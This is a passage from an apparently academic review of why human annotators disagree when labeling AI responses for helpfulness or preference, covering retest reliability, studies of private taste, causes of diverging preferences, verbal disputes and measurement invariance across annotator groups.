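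Their measures of pattern noise also don't cleanly separate disagreement from differences between prompts. The original measure is the spread of the prompts' average labels. On a set of 60 plausible and 40 implausible sentences, it would be 0.49 even if annotators agreed perfectly. Kejriwal and colleagues recognized this and substituted a measure of how much disagreement varies from prompt to prompt. That measure is zero when everyone agrees, but also when annotators split evenly on every prompt. A retest avoids this problem by comparing each person's disagreement with others to their disagreement with themselves.

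Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, developed the split specifically for labeling. They write the label that annotator $i$ believes is right for item $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation of the item and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's stable departure from it. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' $\delta$.) Three further terms cover the ambiguity of the item, the annotator's general tendencies and the noise of the moment. In their illustration, two people judge whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One finds it offensive on both occasions, the other on neither, and each is right by their own standard.

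They tested the approach on a dataset in which four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 items, and explained each decision in writing. Two months later, the same annotators judged the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Chew and colleagues analyzed errors in two ways:

- **Against the consensus.** If an error is a label that departs from the consensus, errors depended mostly on the item. The variance between items was 0.55, compared with 0.09 between annotators.
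- **Against the annotator's own view.** If an error is a label that the annotator later rejected, errors depended almost entirely on the person. The variance between annotators was 1.41, and the variance between items was close to zero.

Four people are too few to say how much annotators differ in general. Accepting an earlier explanation is also different from giving the same label again, since a clear explanation might persuade someone who would otherwise have chosen differently. But the results show that annotators can disagree about an item without any of them doubting their own answer.

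### Private taste in faces

The closest precedent for separating individual from shared judgment comes from research on beauty. Psychologists had reported that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, because the average ratings of their panels were very reliable. Hönekopp objected that a panel's reliability depends on its size, and that agreement between two people is hard to interpret without knowing how consistently each person rates the same faces. If judges' ratings correlate at 0.40 both with one another's and with their own earlier ratings, everything stable in them is shared, whereas a much higher retest correlation means that a good deal of it is specific to each judge.

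He ran three experiments in which people rated photographs from 1 to 7 and rated them again a week later, in a new order.

| Faces | Judges | Retest correlation | Correlation between judges | Private share of stable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 white faces | 31 | 0.74 | 0.39–0.40 | 49% |
| 60 Asian, Black and white faces | 31, equally mixed | 0.72 | 0.31–0.34 | 56% |
| 54 white faces | 100 | 0.73 | 0.42–0.43 | 44% |

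Private and shared taste were therefore about equally strong. These shares leave out differences in how generously people rate overall, and including them raises the private share to 57%, 65% and 57%. It is unclear which set of shares is right, because someone who gives low ratings may dislike the faces or may use the scale differently. In the third experiment, Hönekopp also found that judges who gave higher ratings tended to look at the faces for longer. The correlations were weak, from 0.23 to 0.31, but they suggest that some of the difference in generosity reflected how much people liked the faces. This ambiguity doesn't arise when annotators choose between two responses, since a generous annotator still has to pick one.

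The private share also depends on which faces people rate. When Hönekopp reanalyzed only the half of the faces with middling average ratings, the private share rose to 84%. For the other half, which combined the most and least attractive faces, it was 35%. The variance from private taste was about the same in both halves, at 0.64 and 0.68. The difference came from shared taste, whose variance was 0.13 for the middling faces and 1.26 for the rest.

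A company would see the same effect if it ran its retest on responses of nearly equal quality. Suppose the first company's annotators keep the same $I$ and $E$, but the variance of $G$ falls from 0.30 to 0.05 because the responses are so alike. The retest correlation falls to 0.67 and the correlation between annotators to 0.07, so the gap grows from 0.45 to 0.60 even though nobody's interpretation has changed. Comparisons between projects are therefore only fair if the responses vary in quality to a similar degree.

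A later experiment at Princeton tested the method on extreme cases. About 40 people rated the beauty of 50 faces twice, and two similar groups did the same for invented 3-D objects and for grids of random colors.

| Rated for beauty | Retest correlation | Correlation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Invented objects | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Random color grids | 0.07 | 0.00 |

People didn't agree with one another about either the objects or the grids, so a check that only compared annotators couldn't tell the two apart. But people had real, differing tastes in objects and almost none in grids. Most answers about the grids look like what Ghafouri and colleagues call non-attitudes.

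The Princeton researchers also simulated ratings and found that estimates became reasonably precise with about 60 people and 30 items. Estimates from only two rounds of ratings can still be unreliable. When another group judged the same faces ten times, the estimated shared portion of the stable variance ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on which two rounds the researchers used. A company with few annotators can get only a rough estimate of the gap.

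The balance between shared and private taste also depends on what people are judging. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to art and found that private taste was especially strong for abstract works. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that shared variance exceeds individual variance when people judge something they can see directly, such as how masculine a face is, and that the reverse holds for trustworthiness. Helpfulness seems closer to trustworthiness, so a large individual part in preference labels wouldn't be surprising. The same research found more shared variance when people answered yes or no than when they used a scale, so a gap measured on ratings may not carry over to choices.

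### Ratings of chatbot responses

Few studies of AI responses have measured both kinds of agreement. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a study of similarity ratings, measured both. Its eight annotators rated overall similarity from 1 to 5, then rated similarity of meaning and of form a day later. Three annotators rated each of the 90 main pairs, and each quality had 24 repeats.

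| Quality | Same rating when repeated | Repeats within one point | Different annotators within one point | Krippendorff's alpha between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.373 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.329 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.606 |

Annotators' 100% agreement with themselves isn't directly comparable with the alpha of 0.329 between annotators. The 100% is a raw percentage that counts ratings within one point of each other as agreement, while alpha corrects for chance. By the within-one-point rule, different annotators agreed about 80% of the time, so the gap is roughly 16 to 22 percentage points. The study reports no alpha for the repeats, so nobody can estimate $I$ by subtracting one alpha from the other.

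There were also only 24 repeats. All of them matched, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate reaches down to about 86%, not far above the 84.1% agreement between different annotators rating form. Memory may also have raised the agreement, since the repeats came in the same round as the originals.

Annotators repeated their exact ratings about equally often for meaning and form, but they agreed with one another much less about meaning. If the noise is similar, the extra disagreement should come from stable differences in how people judge meaning. This would fit the finding that people share more of their judgment about things they can see, since a reader can spot form, such as a bulleted list, at a glance.

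However, the researchers had edited some of the responses to make the pairs vary more in form. This editing would raise agreement about form even if annotators' standards varied equally for both qualities, just as mixing attractive and unattractive faces raises agreement about beauty. The study was designed to find out what makes responses seem similar, and it would need far more repeats to measure the part of the ratings that is specific to each annotator.

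### Adding an expert

Comparing annotators with each other shows that they differ, but not which of them is closer to what the designers want. For that, the company needs someone who knows the designers' definition. In the model from Liu and colleagues, an annotator with commitment $\eta$ will agree with the expert, on average over the audited pairs, with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}.$$

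Here $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c$, the measure of how strongly the annotator and the expert lean the same way. It would be 1 if both always had a firm preference for the same response, and 0 if their preferences were unrelated.

Suppose Sam and Ines each agree with the expert 62% of the time. Sam considers every pair properly, so his $\eta$ is 1, but he judges by comfort and his $\bar{c}$ is 0.24. Ines judges by accuracy, as the expert does, and her $\bar{c}$ is 0.40, but she is distracted and guesses on 40% of pairs, so her $\eta$ is 0.6. The product $\bar{c}\eta$ is 0.24 for both, so they get the same audit result.

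Liu and colleagues show that if the company knows $\bar{c}$, the agreement rate contains all the information it needs about commitment. A company that assumed 0.40 was the right value for everyone would conclude that Sam, like Ines, was guessing on 40% of his pairs. It might dock Sam's pay when he was trying hard but had misunderstood the task.

The company can tell them apart with a retest. If a committed annotator's answers fail to match 5% of the time, Sam's answers will match 95% of the time and Ines's will match 77% of the time. The company can use these figures to estimate each person's commitment, then divide 0.24 by that estimate to recover $\bar{c}$.

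| | Agrees with the expert | Agrees with themselves | Estimated commitment ($\eta$) | Estimated alignment with the expert ($\bar{c}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 62% | 95% | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Ines, distracted | 62% | 77% | 0.6 | 0.40 |

Ines needs a break or a lighter workload, while Sam needs clearer instructions.

The retest takes little work, but estimating $\bar{c}$ takes many expert labels. If the expert checks 100 of Sam's pairs and agrees on 62, the 95% confidence interval for his $\bar{c}$ runs from about 0.04 to 0.42, which includes Ines's value. With 400 pairs at the same agreement rate, it runs from about 0.14 to 0.33. A company would probably have to audit several hundred pairs per person, or pool the annotators who seem to judge alike, before it could conclude that a careful annotator was using a different standard.

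Close calls also lower $\bar{c}$. Ines's 0.40 would fall to 0.16 on pairs where she and the expert each favored the more accurate response only 70% of the time, even though they judged by the same standard. The company should therefore audit everyone on the same pairs. High agreement with oneself and low agreement with the expert don't prove that an annotator is trying, because Leo, who always picks the longer response, would show both.

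The expert's own labels are also noisy. Unofficial Google Data Science recommends having a group of experts label the same items, because their agreement with one another limits how well anyone else can agree with them. It describes normalized cross-replication reliability, which divides the chance-corrected agreement between annotators and experts by the square root of the product of the agreement within each group. If agreement is 0.30 among annotators, 0.60 among experts and 0.30 between an annotator and an expert, the score is 0.30 / √(0.30 × 0.60), or about 0.71. This estimates the correlation between the two groups' average labels after removing the effect of disagreement within each group.

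### Two things the gap can't show

Knowing that a large, stable part of Sam's ratings is particular to him doesn't explain why. He may think that "helpful" means comforting, or he may understand that the designers want accuracy but believe that a frightened person should be comforted first. Either way he would give the same ratings, so the correlations would be the same. Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the question if he had interpreted it differently, but consider personalization if his values really differed.

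*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) classifies tasks by whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal. When annotators report something anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is noise to remove. When they have to draw on their own beliefs, as in identifying sexist language, disagreement is signal to keep, although some noise will remain. A retest can estimate how much noise remains, but it can't show whether the remaining disagreement reflects people's beliefs about sexism or their understanding of the instructions.

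The gap also fails to reveal any interpretation that all the annotators share. Suppose everyone at the first company, including the expert, reads "helpful" as comforting. The 0.45 that was peculiar to individuals becomes part of $G$, so the correlation between annotators rises to 0.75, equal to the retest correlation, and the gap disappears. The expert audit would also show high agreement. Agreement can be high even when outsiders would find the labels absurd. In an example from Kraus and Kroll, coders agreed in putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* and a crime drama in the same category of violence. The health company would get the same figures if everyone had judged accuracy.

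## Different interpretations of a criterion and different values

Ghafouri and colleagues advise rewriting the question if Sam misread it, but considering personalization if his values differ. This advice assumes that a company can tell the two cases apart. There is plenty of evidence that people interpret the same word as referring to different qualities when they judge, but much less about why.

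### Five schools of essay readers

Some of the clearest evidence comes from essay grading. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, and the researchers deliberately let them use their own standards. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

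The researchers then used factor analysis to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together more than general agreement would predict. More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader, and separating the two would require a retest. The rest came from substantial agreement about which papers were good and from five "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Review Essay*, lists the qualities behind the five as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor, meaning the personal qualities that come through in the writing. The schools didn't simply follow professions, since readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

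Averaging the grades would have hidden these differences, since 53 readers whose grades correlate at 0.31 produce an average with a reliability of about 0.96.

The number of schools is less certain than their existence. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, found three weak groups among 20 readers and warned that the groups might be due to chance. With only 38 essays, two readers with unrelated standards can easily show a correlation of 0.3 by chance, whereas with 300 papers chance will seldom produce more than about 0.11. Later specialists in writing assessment, Haswell among them, criticized the five factors for reducing what readers value to a short list. Haswell has since defended Diederich, who wanted a common vocabulary that would help teachers resolve their differences. This modest use of the result doesn't require every reader to belong to exactly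 one school.

### What annotators are told to judge

Anthropic ran something close to the essay experiment in 2022, when it collected its widely used data on helpfulness and harmlessness and mostly let its workers apply their own sense of the two words. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports that OpenAI researchers had labelers assess responses on 12 separate qualities that same year, including overall quality, hallucination and toxicity, but that most later work has used only a choice between two responses.

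Commercial projects have since moved to the intricate instructions that Lambert describes, but annotators for two public datasets from 2024 still finish with one broad judgment. MultiPref annotators say which response they prefer and whether it is slightly or significantly better, and HelpSteer2 annotators score each response's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students judge the "quality" of responses in 720 items from the Anthropic data, without explaining how to interpret the word. Two students judged each item, and each did so twice, once by choosing between the responses and once by scoring each response separately. When choosing directly, the two students gave the same answer (the first response, the second, or neither) 59% of the time. A student's choices matched their own scores only 60% of the time.

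Chance-corrected agreement was somewhat higher within a student (0.50) than between students (0.40), so students did carry some standard of their own from one format to the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, or different aspects of one thing. But no student repeated the same format, so part of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed about a third of their choices even when the question stayed the same.

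### Why preferences diverge

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators favored different responses, leaving out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten types. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

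| Cause | What divides the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Two valid ways to take the user's request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How expert a reader to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies declining | 16% | 0% |
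| Capabilities | Whether to decline for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake was noticed, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and annotators disagreed about which was better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

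The rate of disagreement alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose all four of MultiPref's annotators lean toward the same response on every pair and each picks it 90% of the time. At least one will still pick the other response on 34% of pairs. So the conclusion depends on the researchers' reading of the examples. Three of them labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. A reader can nearly always find a reason why somebody might prefer the shorter answer, whether or not the annotator who chose it had one. The two experts who tried to explain Abercrombie and colleagues' unstable labels this way had little success. Retests on the diverging pairs would show how much of the disagreement persists.

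The list does help separate two problems that look alike in the data. When a task is underspecified, annotators may share one idea of helpfulness but understand the user differently. For example, a user told a model to pretend to be a database server. One response described such a server, while the other imitated its command prompt. Redefining "helpful" wouldn't settle which of these the user wanted. With verbosity, annotators all understand the request but disagree about what makes an answer good.

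Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models favored one response about as strongly when annotators had split as when they had agreed. This happened even when the researchers trained the models on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. They then trained models that predict a spread of rewards, which were better at telling pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. Such a model can represent that Ines and Sam disagree, but not what they disagree about.

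### The same label for different reasons

Annotators can also agree on a label while using different criteria, as Sam and Ada do when they both choose response B. Researchers have documented this by having annotators explain their own labels, although in a task about sentence meaning rather than preference labeling.

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), 48 people judged whether one sentence was true, false or undetermined given another, and explained each answer. Each of the 122 items received at least ten explanations. On 16 items (13%), people chose the same label for very different reasons. In one, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and annotators judged the statement "I'm so sick of summer". One person called it false because the speaker was talking about winter, and another because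 someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. On 28 items, people differed over which part of the statement they were meant to judge.

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted these explanations and those from a second dataset into eight types of reasoning, and compared four annotators in each dataset who worked on the same items. In the first dataset, one annotator relied on inferences from everyday knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. The annotators' reasoning overlapped only slightly more when all four gave the same label (0.62, where 1 is complete overlap) than when their labels included all three options (0.54). In the second dataset the gap was larger (0.76 against 0.50). Annotators also gave different labels for the same reason. Two might both point out that the passage doesn't mention something, but one would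 label the statement false and the other undetermined.

People may write explanations that justify a label after the fact, so their stated reasons don't necessarily show how they decided. Still, the individual habits Hong and colleagues found extended over more than 100 items per person. A company that looks only at labels would not see these habits.

### Interpretations that a whole pool shares

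When most annotators favor the same unintended quality, such as length, agreement rises and nothing looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that annotators as a group tend to prefer longer responses, but found that individuals often disagree about length. Both can be true if most annotators prefer longer responses and a minority prefer shorter ones. Majority voting then strengthens the group's preference. If each annotator independently picks the longer response 70% of the time, a majority of five will pick it 84% of the time.

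Confidence may work similarly. If annotators reward an assured tone and can't check the facts, a second annotator won't correct the first.

The most direct recent test, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), concerns emotional support. The researchers used GPT-5.6 to generate about 9,000 responses to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post with no special instructions, in the role of a close friend, and in the role of a licensed therapist. The researchers distinguished soothing a person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's own account of it. If a user is furious with a colleague, for example, a soothing reply accepts that the anger is understandable, while an endorsing reply agrees that the colleague acted out of spite.

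The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the uninstructed model, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Ninety-four members of the public then rated 90 of the responses, with about three people rating each, and two clinically trained annotators coded 60 of the same responses. The lay majority detected endorsement in 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked (60%, confidence interval 42% to 75%). Lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, rating the uninstructed model 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

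The raters' helpfulness scores took no account of a difference the experts considered important. This result is clearer evidence of that shared omission than of a shared liking for comfort. If the raters had rewarded soothing, the friend and the therapist should have scored noticeably higher than the uninstructed model, and they didn't. The raters also agreed poorly with one another when asked directly about endorsement (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they weren't applying a common rule to it.

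The expert standard is also shaky here, because the two experts' agreement on endorsement was only 0.40 (interval 0.04 to 0.64) and the 60% counts only instances on which they agreed. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when somebody really has been treated badly, and they didn't measure how any response affected a distressed person. The health company could conclude, more narrowly, that a "helpful" label from the public is little evidence of whether a response agreed with a user too readily. It would have to ask that question separately, and probably ask people with training.

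Replacing people with AI models doesn't avoid the problem. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models labeling their 720 items tended to agree with one another more than the students did, and they interpreted this as a possible sign of bias and a lack of diversity.

### Five sources of trouble

We can sort these cases using the five sources of annotation problems that Harvey and colleagues distinguish, based on their literature review and interviews. Each source can make a label differ from the truth the company was trying to capture.

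| Source | Definition | How it might arise at the health company | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator didn't follow the instructions | Leo picks the longer response without reading | Retrain, give feedback or filter annotators |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't contain enough information | Nobody told Sam what "helpful" covers | Improve the instructions or the labeling scheme |
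| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | The user doesn't say whether they have a heart condition | Reprocess or filter the data |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or assumptions | Sam thinks a frightened person needs comfort before facts | Improve the instructions or the labeling scheme |
| Identity | The annotator isn't the kind of annotator the company wanted | A worker submits a chatbot's choices as a person's | Filter annotators |

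Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that managers often attribute all low agreement to annotator error and reject large numbers of annotators without paying them, even though unclear instructions or items are likelier causes. Rejecting the annotators leaves those causes in place for the next group.

This scheme has the same remedy for ambiguity and subjectivity, which is reasonable if a company wants to measure a concept it has already defined. The company could tell Sam that accuracy takes priority over comfort, and he could follow the rule whether he had misunderstood the word or disagreed with the priority. But if he disagreed, the rule would remove his disagreement from the data without changing his mind. Ghafouri and colleagues would want to keep that disagreement if it came from his values.

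The sources of disagreement can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review that groups them into data, task and annotator factors, points out that people with different backgrounds can interpret an ambiguous text in systematically different ways. A company that looked for a single cause in such a case would choose the wrong fix for part of the problem.

### Can labels separate a reading from a value?

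Ghafouri and colleagues treat the three readings of "helpful" as different constructs. But earlier in the same paper, they write that abstract concepts such as helpfulness "involve implicit tradeoffs that annotators weight differently based on their values". If so, Sam and Ines could share one concept of helpfulness and differ only in how much weight they give its parts, which would be a disagreement over values.

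A simple model shows why the labels can't decide between these descriptions. Suppose each annotator $a$ scores a response by adding up its accuracy, comfort and practicality, each weighted by how much it counts for that person:

$$u_a = w_{a,1}\cdot\text{accuracy} + w_{a,2}\cdot\text{comfort} + w_{a,3}\cdot\text{practicality}.$$

Suppose response A scores 8, 2 and 2 on the three qualities, and response B scores 3, 7 and 8. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, Ines gives A 6.8 and B 3.9. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, Sam gives A 3.2 and B 6.3. With weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, Ada gives A 3.2 and B 6.9. Given enough labels, a company could estimate all of these weights. But Sam's weight of 0.7 for comfort would be the same whether it came from a dictionary definition of the criterion or from a conviction about how to treat frightened people.

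Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different types of response need different treatment, even if a richer statistical model, with separate parameters for each annotator, could fit them all well. They are right in Sam's case. A model that included his weights would predict his labels well, but the company would still have to decide whether to serve users according to those weights or ask him a clearer question.

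### Taking the word away

Philosophers have a test for a closely related problem. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. Its main example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. People agree about who moved where but argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

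To find out whether a dispute is verbal, Chalmers recommends the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose settlement would settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly substantive. If there isn't, it is verbal, with an exception for words so basic that nothing can replace them.

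Subscripts can also give each person's meaning its own word. "Helpful₁" could mean that a response informs the user accurately, and "helpful₂" that it comforts the user. Ines and Sam may then agree that A is more helpful₁ and B is more helpful₂. They may still disagree about something else, such as which response the assistant ought to send.

Applied to the nervous speaker, the test separates two versions of Sam who give identical "helpful" labels.

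| Question | Ines | Sam, if he misread the word | Sam, if his priorities differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | A | B | B |
| Which explains the symptoms more accurately? | A | A | A |
| Which is more comforting? | B | B | B |
| Which should the health assistant send? | A | A | B |

If Sam misread the word, he thought he had to pick the kinder reply, though he agrees with Ines that a health assistant should inform people. Defining the term ends their dispute. If he has different priorities, he still disagrees with her when the word is removed. Clearer instructions could then make him label like Ines, but only personalization, or some other way of giving weight to both views, would take account of his disagreement. The last row therefore provides most of the evidence needed to draw Ghafouri and colleagues' distinction, but it requires an extra question or two.

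Chalmers also describes merely verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence because they mean different things by it, as when Sam and Ada both label response B as better. Asking them the same questions would reveal this, since Sam would choose B as the more comforting response and Ada would choose it as the one that gives the user more to do.

### Where the test is less clear

Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. A company can't do that with its annotators, because their labels have already gone into the training data. If one of them misread "helpful" on 5,000 pairs, the reward model has learned that misreading, and the company has to relabel or discard those pairs. Chalmers allows that the meaning of a word matters when something depends on it, as with the terms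 of a law or a contract. The same applies to an annotator's instructions, which are a kind of contract.

Many disputes are partly about what a word means and partly about values. Sam could have misread "helpful" and also care more about comfort than Ines does. Defining the word would then change only some of his labels, so the company would need both remedies.

A harder objection, which Chalmers considers, is that people may disagree about a word's meaning because they disagree about the cases, instead of the other way round. This is plausible for "helpful", since calling a reply helpful is partly a way of recommending it. Sam may never have asked himself what the word means. He may call comforting replies helpful because he thinks people in distress need comfort, in which case his interpretation of the word came from his values. Some philosophers go further and argue that people who disagree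 over whether a word applies are often negotiating how everyone should use it, and that the outcome matters. On this view, arguing about what counts as helpful is one way of arguing about what an assistant should do.

If values often produce different readings in this way, the company can partly avoid choosing between a better question and a pluralistic method. It could ask the narrow question to get clean labels for accuracy, ask separately which response the assistant should send, and consider pluralistic methods only for the disagreement that remains. This would let the company apply Kraus and Kroll's distinction between noise and signal by clarifying the task and treating the remaining disagreement as signal. But a clear instruction can also hide a real difference, as when Sam labels for accuracy as instructed, so the question about what to send has to leave room for raters' own values.

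### When the question is only "which do you prefer?"

MultiPref's annotators had to say which response they preferred, and it is unclear how Sam could get that wrong. If the company wants to know what he prefers, then his preference is the construct, and his choice of the comforting reply measures it correctly. His interpretation can be idiosyncratic only if there is an intended one that it departs from.

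Test-retest checks miss two kinds of misreading. First, annotators can differ over whose point of view to take. Someone judging a stranger's question might choose the reply they would like to receive, the one that would suit the stranger, or the one they would expect a company to send. This confusion is less likely when people rate answers to their own questions, as in PRISM and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Second, annotators can differ over whether "prefer" refers only to style or also covers whether the answer is true.

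The missing construct also matters when somebody uses the labels. A developer who collects preferences, trains a reward model on them and then describes the resulting chatbot as more helpful is making a claim about something the annotators were not asked to judge. Sam's labels are a valid record of what Sam prefers, but they may be poor evidence of what helps a nervous speaker. Retraining Sam would not fix this, because the problem is in the developer's inference.

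Chalmers's test has trouble with this question because it works by replacing a word with plainer descriptions. He accepts that the method can fail for very basic terms. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it could leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. "Prefer" and "better" are nearly that basic. The company can ask Sam what he prefers about a response, but if he and Ines agree on every description and still choose differently, they may be unable to state their disagreement in other words. That would be weak evidence that their dispute was verbal and better evidence that they want different things.

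### Disagreement about what actually helps

Some disagreements fit neither of the remedies that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. Suppose Ada chose response B because she used to have stage fright and could never take in an explanation the night before a talk. She and Ines may both take "helpful" to mean whatever leaves the user better able to give the talk, and want the same thing for the user, but disagree on the factual question of which reply would do that. Rewording the question wouldn't resolve this, and a personalized chatbot would give each of them the reply she believes in, though one of them may be mistaken. The company would learn more by finding out which reply helps nervous speakers.

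The strongest case for keeping disagreement applies here. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that disagreement helps people get things right, so it matters for more than fairness and in more than subjective tasks. Annotators with different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a task and are less likely to make the same mistakes. In one of their examples, a group labeling conversations with a healthcare AI system would need medical background, knowledge of the particular case, and ways of reasoning from both. They expect the benefit to be greatest in tasks that are complex, uncertain, or dependent on personal experience, and small in routine ones.

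They call this risk perspectival homogenization, which occurs when some step in development unjustifiably excludes or dilutes relevant disagreement. A majority vote excludes the minority's answer, and an average dilutes it. A definition of "helpful" could have the same effect before labeling begins. If the health company defines "helpful" as accurate, Ada will label for accuracy, and the company won't learn what she knows about stage fright. Whoever wrote the definition may know less about frightened users than the annotators do.

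Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement among informed people is evidence about how reliable a judgment is, so frequent disagreement in a dataset should lower confidence in a system trained on that dataset. Developers often delete this evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that both datasets in their study had previously been published only with combined labels, and that the public version of HelpSteer2 excluded the samples on which annotators disagreed most. They had to obtain the individual annotations to study the disagreement.

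Not every disagreement is worth preserving. Fazelpour and Fleisher limit their claim to relevant disagreement, and Leo's habit of choosing the longer response isn't relevant. A company that needs to measure one narrow quality, such as accuracy, can still do so, as long as it doesn't call the result helpfulness. The argument is strongest against settling a contested question by definition and then treating people who answered it differently as a measurement problem.

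Fazelpour and Fleisher also recommend that people exchange their reasons as well as their judgments. In annotation, this would leave the three annotators' labels unchanged but let a company learn that Ada's choice rests on experience that Ines lacks, while Sam's rests on what he thinks people owe one another. The company might then run a trial to settle Ada's disagreement with Ines and consider offering users a choice of tone in response to Sam's.

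### Interpretations that shift within one person

All of these proposals assume that each annotator has a single interpretation. *It's Up to Interpretation*, a 2026 conference paper, questions this. It argues that the same person may interpret the same text differently depending on mood, attention and frame of reference, so alignment research should consider a person's internal state as well as who the person is. In its experiments, different emotional states produced different preferences, but these differences disappeared when the labels were combined. Standard measures of agreement between annotators couldn't distinguish this structured variation from random noise.

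The annotators in these experiments were language models, so the results don't show how much human preferences shift with mood. A model asked to judge as an anxious person may reproduce a common idea of anxiety and exaggerate its effects. The results do support the narrower point that the agreement statistics would miss these shifts in people if they existed. Evidence of such shifts in people comes mainly from survey research such as Zaller's.

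If people's preferences vary with their mood, Sam might choose the comforting reply after a bad night and the informative one after a good one. The change would appear as inconsistency on a retest. Improving the question might not help, since he would understand it the same way on both days, and a model of his personal preferences would average the two moods and fit neither. To find out whether this happens, a company would have to record how annotators feel at each session, repeat the same items over several weeks, and check whether their choices shift the same way whenever a mood returns.

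## Testing whether groups of annotators interpret a criterion differently

Before comparing two groups, such as teenagers and adults, psychologists often test whether their questions mean the same thing to both. A company can run the same tests on groups of annotators. Suppose half of the health company's annotators are former nurses, like Ines, and the other half are former customer support workers, like Sam. If the nurses mostly read "helpful" as accurate and the support workers mostly read it as comforting, everyone could pass a retest even though the two groups would label the same responses differently.

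### When a difference between groups is a measurement problem

Let $\theta$ be a response's standing on the intended construct, here its accuracy. Let $X$ be the rating it receives and $G$ the group of the annotator who rates it. The question has measurement invariance if

$$P(X \mid \theta, G) = P(X \mid \theta).$$

In other words, if we already know how accurate a response is, learning which group rated it doesn't help us predict the rating. Sočan (2026) gives this definition in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* but considers it too restrictive and too hard to check as a whole, so researchers test parts of it.

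Groups can give different ratings even when they interpret the question the same way. For example, the nurses' ratings would be lower if the company happened to send them worse responses. A difference between groups suggests that they interpret the question differently only if it remains among responses of equal accuracy.

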